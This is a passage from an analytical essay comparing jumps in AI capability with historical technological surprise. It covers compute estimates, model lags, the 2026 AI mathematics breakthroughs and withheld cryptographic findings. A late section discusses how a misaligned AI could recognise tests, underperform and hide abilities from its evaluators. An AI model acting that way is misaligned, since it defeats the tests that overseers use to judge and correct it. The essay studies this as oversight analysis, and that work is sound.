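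Estimates for a whole country need other methods. One is to multiply the number of chips a company makes by their speed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates this way that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Another is to look for a bottleneck. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplies in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI handles this shortage better than the CIA handled one in 1947, because it tests how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

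But a rival does not need to own its chips or keep them at home. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, the foreign capacity that China uses remotely equals about 1 million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

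Even China's data centres are hard for outsiders to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant does not file company reports in the United States, several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most of the sources are in Chinese. The paper's own building-by-building count came to more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 expected in the United States by the end of 2026.

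That makes China look more than two-fifths as strong as the United States. Counting AI chips makes it look about one-seventh as strong. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. Both counts could be right, because many data centres hold ordinary servers and Huawei's chips do less with each unit of power. An analyst who reports only one figure could badly mislead a government.

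### Equal hardware, unequal models

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives a reason to expect less from counting chips. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a company get the same ability from less computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

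Some of those estimates were several times too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating that one group of Claude models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on the cost of running them. He now thinks they may have used about a quarter of that. He also points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but not all, so the largest could still have used more than 10²⁶.

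Outsiders cannot check Kaplan's figures, but the statement is somewhat more credible because it goes against Anthropic's own policy position. The company has long supported limits on chip exports, and the news that good models need fewer chips than people thought weakens the case for those limits.

Epoch AI estimates the Horinger site's top speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If all its chips worked on one model at a third of that speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, or about six weeks with the more precise 16-bit numbers that many training runs use. In practice the site probably serves many customers, and chips in separate buildings are hard to use as one machine. But Horinger, with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, could apparently do as much computation as went into most of this year's Claude models. Whether it could produce models as good depends on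 methods and data, which satellite images cannot show.

Suppose two programmes have identical data centres, and each trains one model a year with the same number of operations. One doubles the efficiency of its methods every year, and the other quadruples it. The table shows how much computation each year's model would have needed with the first year's methods.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
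|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Efficiency quadruples each year | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

After two years the faster programme has a model worth 16 units, which the slower one will not match for another two years. An analyst with a perfect count of chips would call the two programmes equal. Satellites would show the slower programme building four times as many data centres to close the gap, but the faster one got ahead without building anything. At these rates, the faster programme could start with a fourteenth of its rival's hardware, the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, and catch up in a little under four years.

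The example treats hardware and methods as separate, which is too simple. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

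With the same researchers and a fourteenth of the computing power, a programme would improve its methods about 3.3 times more slowly. If the formula is roughly right, an analyst who counts a rival's chips can learn something about its future methods as well as its present capacity. The exponents are only estimates, though, and the formula describes a programme that has to discover everything itself. A rival that reads other people's papers, or steals their secrets, can progress faster than its own experiments would allow.

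Some methods also help large programmes more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A programme with little hardware would gain less from such a technique, which is another reason for outsiders to keep counting a rival's chips.

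Much of the progress seems to come from data, which is especially hard for outsiders to observe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling each year. The runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the largest models may behave differently. Even companies that release their models' weights rarely explain their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

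Someone inside the company would learn more, but perhaps not as much as a government would hope. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so a spy who copied the same documents would have the same difficulty.

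Companies can choose to reveal more. Kaplan published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training, and OpenAI had done the same in November. Such a curve reflects both hardware and methods, so it would correct some errors in a chip count. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Its accuracy also depends on the company's honesty, and a rival planning a surprise would not publish it.

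### Testing the models a rival releases

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test what it does instead of guessing from the inputs used to build it. If the weights are public, they can run it on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models, including R1, and published the results in September 2025. The best American model in the comparison did better on almost every test, and in programming and cybersecurity it solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls, so it had some interest in finding a gap. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat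 many of the tests.

Other analysts express the gap as time. Raschka takes a downloadable model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model, one whose weights the company does not release, first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed. Lags measured this way grow by a day every day until the next release, so one taken just after a release makes the rival look closer than one taken just before.

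| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo (American) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |

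The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as downloadable models could. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so it took about 4.4 months to grow by that much.

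The estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities, so no single number describes how far behind a rival is. They also compare downloadable models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing China with the United States, because Ergo is American and some Chinese companies keep their best weights private. Cloutier and colleagues add that every benchmark, or standard test, belongs to a particular period, and they think it is a mistake to rank models from several years on the same set of benchmarks. Old tests become too easy to separate the best models, which can make a gap look smaller than it is.

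A lag of several months may not give much protection either. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the web browser Firefox. The model studied repairs that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. That result is more useful than the model's rank to a government worried about its own computers.

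Tests of released models give only a lower limit on what a rival can do. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. The lag he measures depends on three things:

measured lag = true lag + rival's delay before release − leader's delay before release

Release dates don't show outsiders when a rival finished its model. Suppose the leading company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a rival finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in July. The rival finished five months after the leader, but the lag measured from release dates is three months. If the rival had instead finished in January, level with the leader, and kept its model private until July, the measured lag and the results of every test on the released model would be the same. Companies usually want customers, which limits how long they wait.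 A military programme has no such reason to release a model, and if it didn't, outsiders would have nothing to test.

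## Which kind of surprise a jump in AI ability resembles

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps private, so some of what AI systems can do becomes public only when a company decides to show it. Developers can also be surprised, because they don't know exactly what a new model can do until they have trained it. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large compared with what observers expected over the same period. Judging the size of a jump therefore requires a record of what people expected, and there is a good one for mathematics in 2026.

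### The mathematics results of 2026

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said on an Epoch AI podcast that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. He thought the biggest obstacle was length, since no model could do a task that takes a person six months. By May his view of the models was obsolete, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In July Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made much progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its next model had found each solution for less than $2,000.

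That month, The Decoder reported that AI had not yet solved any problem in the two hardest categories that Epoch AI tracked. Then on 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Software had checked complete proofs for 42 per cent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

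*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the whole wave. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Frequently mentioned problems are not necessarily difficult, but that could hardly explain an increase this large.

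Mathematicians were surprised in different ways. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses within days of the October release. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field, on OpenAI's list, and had expected this to happen about a year later. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". In the Defense Intelligence Agency's terms, Wu was surprised because he or she misjudged the speed of progress, and Santens was surprised by a breakthrough.

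### What forecasters had expected

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides an early test of the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its tournament whether an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

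One unlikely event proves little, since something with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 tries. But later forecasts missed in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The wait was 23 months at most, about a fifteenth of the nearly 30 years the researchers expected, while the wait for the Soviet bomb was about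 a quarter of what the CIA expected.

Todd's forecasts were better than most but still underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions and having new ideas.

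Other forecasts expected progress too soon. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and found only the one about the Olympiad correct. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. Todd's selection may lean towards forecasts that were too cautious, because AI progressed unusually fast in mathematics. The two records are compatible if company leaders predicted advances too early and nearly everyone else predicted them too late. Todd found that events the leaders promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

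Forecasters were also much better at predicting the effects of AI than its abilities. Most of them, including Todd, expected little change in employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. A government could therefore underestimate what AI can do and still correctly predict that it would have little effect so far.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Part of the error came from reading scores on the wrong scale. Todd says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2 per cent to 64 per cent in two and a half years. A forecaster who saw only the rise from 2 to 4 per cent and expected two more points every six months would predict 12 per cent.

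Long tasks can make the change look even more abrupt. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task about 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens as the model's error rate repeatedly halves.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
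|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% | 29% |

An observer who tested only 200-step tasks would see almost no success for three rows and then a rapid rise. The 50-step column gives earlier warning, because success on those tasks reaches 28 per cent two halvings before success on the 200-step tasks does. A defender who knows how long a dangerous task is can therefore watch for the same improvement on shorter ones.

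Repeated attempts can let a model succeed at a task sooner, if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. A model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Mathematics suits this method because software can check a proof. Attacks on computer systems often suit it too, because the attacker can see whether they worked.

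However, real mistakes are not independent, and some can be undone. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can also do far better than the figures in the table. The calculation shows why smooth progress can produce a sudden change, but not when that change will happen.

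Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden gains are real or an effect of measurement. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) found that many apparent jumps came from tests that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) complicates this finding by showing that models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, split on some tasks into those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The chance of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but a company that trains one large model could still see a jump.

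The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought the results were consistent with a gain roughly on trend. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

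The dispute matters more for warning than for the damage. A code that an attacker can almost break still protects its users, so the consequences arrive suddenly even if the skill grew smoothly. But if it did, partial results could have revealed it earlier. OpenAI's ten proofs in August were one such result, two months before the 372. They did not make the rest easy to foresee. On 22 September, two weeks before the release, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody could predict where the field would be in three months.

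### Abilities that a company holds back

OpenAI had known about many of the October results for at least some days before the public learned of them. An unreleased internal model produced them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The version linked in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) is dated 23 September, 13 days before the release. Aaronson, a computer scientist, adds that OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians, so people chose the date, much as governments choose when to display a weapon.

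Thirteen days did no obvious harm, since Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. Cryptography is different, because it depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

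The government's warnings from three days earlier did not quite agree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a notice of its own, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is mainly to secrets that a capable government would work hard to read. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is, because the companies have not named the affected methods.

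This case counts against one claim in the Hoover paper. In May 2026 Langan Riekhof and Lin wrote that surprise at the emergence of a technology was less likely today because research is so open. Seven months later two companies held important findings that other researchers could not examine. But the secrecy was far from complete. Willison mentions that Anthropic had published earlier cryptographic weaknesses in late July, after spending $100,000 running a model, so anyone following the subject knew AI could find such weaknesses. Outsiders did not know the extent of the ability, which is a common gap in cases of technological surprise.

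Someone who breaks a code can read messages without the victim noticing, as Britain did with the Bombe. A foreign government that found the same weaknesses might read messages for years while its targets believed they were safe. Stealth, in Axelrod's terms, would be high. Persistence is harder to judge. The companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make them too, but they do not say whether they found the same weaknesses.

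Withholding the dates of the discoveries hides how far ahead the companies are, but it also prevents other defenders from estimating how long they have. Suppose the companies made the discoveries in September 2026 and a foreign laboratory, eight months behind, makes them in May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to safer methods in the first half of 2027, with critical ones earlier, so some systems might still be exposed. If the companies made the discoveries in November instead, the laboratory would make them in July, after the planned move. Organisations that start moving later would be exposed in both cases.

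The remedy does not depend on that date. Engineers had already developed "post-quantum" encryption, which resists quantum computers by using different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Langan Riekhof and Lin had recommended preparing response plans for when quantum computing could break existing encryption. AI produced a related danger first, but much of the preparation is still useful. This supports Kott and Finkel, who prefer having the means to recover over trying to predict exactly what will happen.

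Even a well-placed evaluator can struggle to tell when a private model passed an important threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen extensive private data and was judging models nearly four months old. An outside government would have had much less information.

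### Systems that might hide what they can do

In the cryptographic case, people hold the findings and decide when to disclose them. An AI system might also perform worse than it could, or avoid conduct that would count against it, when it is likely to face a test. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could in principle hide some of its abilities if it were able to recognise tests, and act on its aims only where nobody was watching.

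Anthropic considered this possibility in its *Risk Report* and argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that those capabilities might be stronger than it believed and that models might recognise tests more often. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report, so a closer study might settle more.

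Passing a test provides little reassurance if the test may miss what it is meant to detect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models would conceal a dangerous ability, and that 40 of those 50 recognise the test, hide the ability and pass. The other 950 have nothing to conceal and all pass. A model that passes then has a 4 per cent chance of concealing something, compared with 5 per cent before the test. If only 5 of the 50 recognised the test, a pass would lower the chance to 0.5 per cent. Running the first test ten times would not help if the models recognised it by the same feature every time, just as more evidence did not help the CIA while it trusted the surveys of Soviet ore.

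Developers can run the same model thousands of times, change its surroundings, examine its internal calculations and retrain it. No intelligence service could ever do this with a foreign army. These methods may eventually make a model's concealment easier to detect than a general's plans, but they are not yet good enough to establish whether a model is concealing something. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' training may simply teach models to do well on the tests.

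Testers can also miss an ability that has not been concealed. They may ask the wrong question, give the model too little time, or try too few problems. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted. Someone who gave it ten of those problems at random would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail all ten, and might have concluded that it could not do research mathematics. That would have been an ordinary error about capability, so an unexpected result is not in itself evidence that the model hid anything.

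### The rival answers

The questions that separated surprise attack from technological surprise give different results for the mathematics, the cryptographic findings and a system that conceals.

| | Mathematics results | Restricted cryptographic findings | An AI system that conceals an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider needs to learn | Whether current methods will work on harder problems | What the holder has found, and what it will do with it | What the system can do, and whether it behaves differently when unobserved |
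| How long the threat takes to develop | Years of research, with the visible results in months | Unknown, because the companies withhold the dates; use could be quick | Months of training; action could take minutes |
| Whether anyone can change the outcome after the estimate | Developers can speed up or slow down, but do not choose what will work | Yes, by disclosing, using or withholding the findings | Possibly the system itself, which might also respond to being tested |
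| How a mistake comes to light | Quickly, when developers publish or a forecast date passes | When the holder discloses, or perhaps never | When the system acts, if anyone notices; a false suspicion may never be settled |

Technological surprise describes a jump in AI ability well when a rival has the ability and the defender has no answer ready. The best argument for this description is that forecasters usually knew AI might one day do advanced mathematics but misjudged how soon, as analysts had with the Soviet bomb. The remedy is similar too, since safer encryption, like torpedo nets, protects its owner whenever the attack comes. The cryptographic findings fit the description well for a government that does not have them, but less well for users whom the companies have warned. The mathematics results fit badly because they gave no adversary an obvious advantage.

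One argument for treating a jump more like an attack is that someone must still decide to use the ability once it exists. Software needs no troop trains or fuel depots, so a defender may see no preparations between the decision and the act. The companies made such a decision when they disclosed the cryptographic findings, although they did so to warn people. The closest match to an attack would be a system that concealed an ability. Its observers would face deception and might see the same good behaviour whether or not the system was dangerous, in which case more of the same evidence would not help them.

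The objection to the comparison with attack is that it likens a hypothetical system to a general with a plan. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the current risk was low because they estimated that models weren't yet capable enough, and Germany expected no invasion of France in 1943 for the same kind of reason. This reassurance weakens as models improve, and weakens faster if they are concealing the capability itself. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how the evidence would mislead us than for describing any system known to exist.

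Langan Riekhof and Lin allow for surprise with no perpetrator. They think some technologies could have effects so large that they would matter more than who was behind them, and that nobody need have intended the disruption. The mathematics results support this better than the other cases do. In 2024 nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic could have decided that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so a spy with access to every meeting would have learned what people hoped for but found no plan to report. The Soviets didn't plan to surprise Germany with the T-34 either, but it was still an enemy's tank, whereas mathematicians had no enemy. Even people who welcomed the mathematics results were unprepared for them.

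The forecasts Todd records weaken this answer somewhat. The heads of AI companies predicted progress better than superforecasters, researchers or the public, and their main error was expecting it a little too early. Identifiable people knew something useful and said it openly, but they had products to sell, which gave listeners a reason to discount them. Americans had discounted the Soviet announcements about Sputnik for similar reasons. To the extent that better listening would have helped, the surprise came partly from the listeners, not only from the technology.
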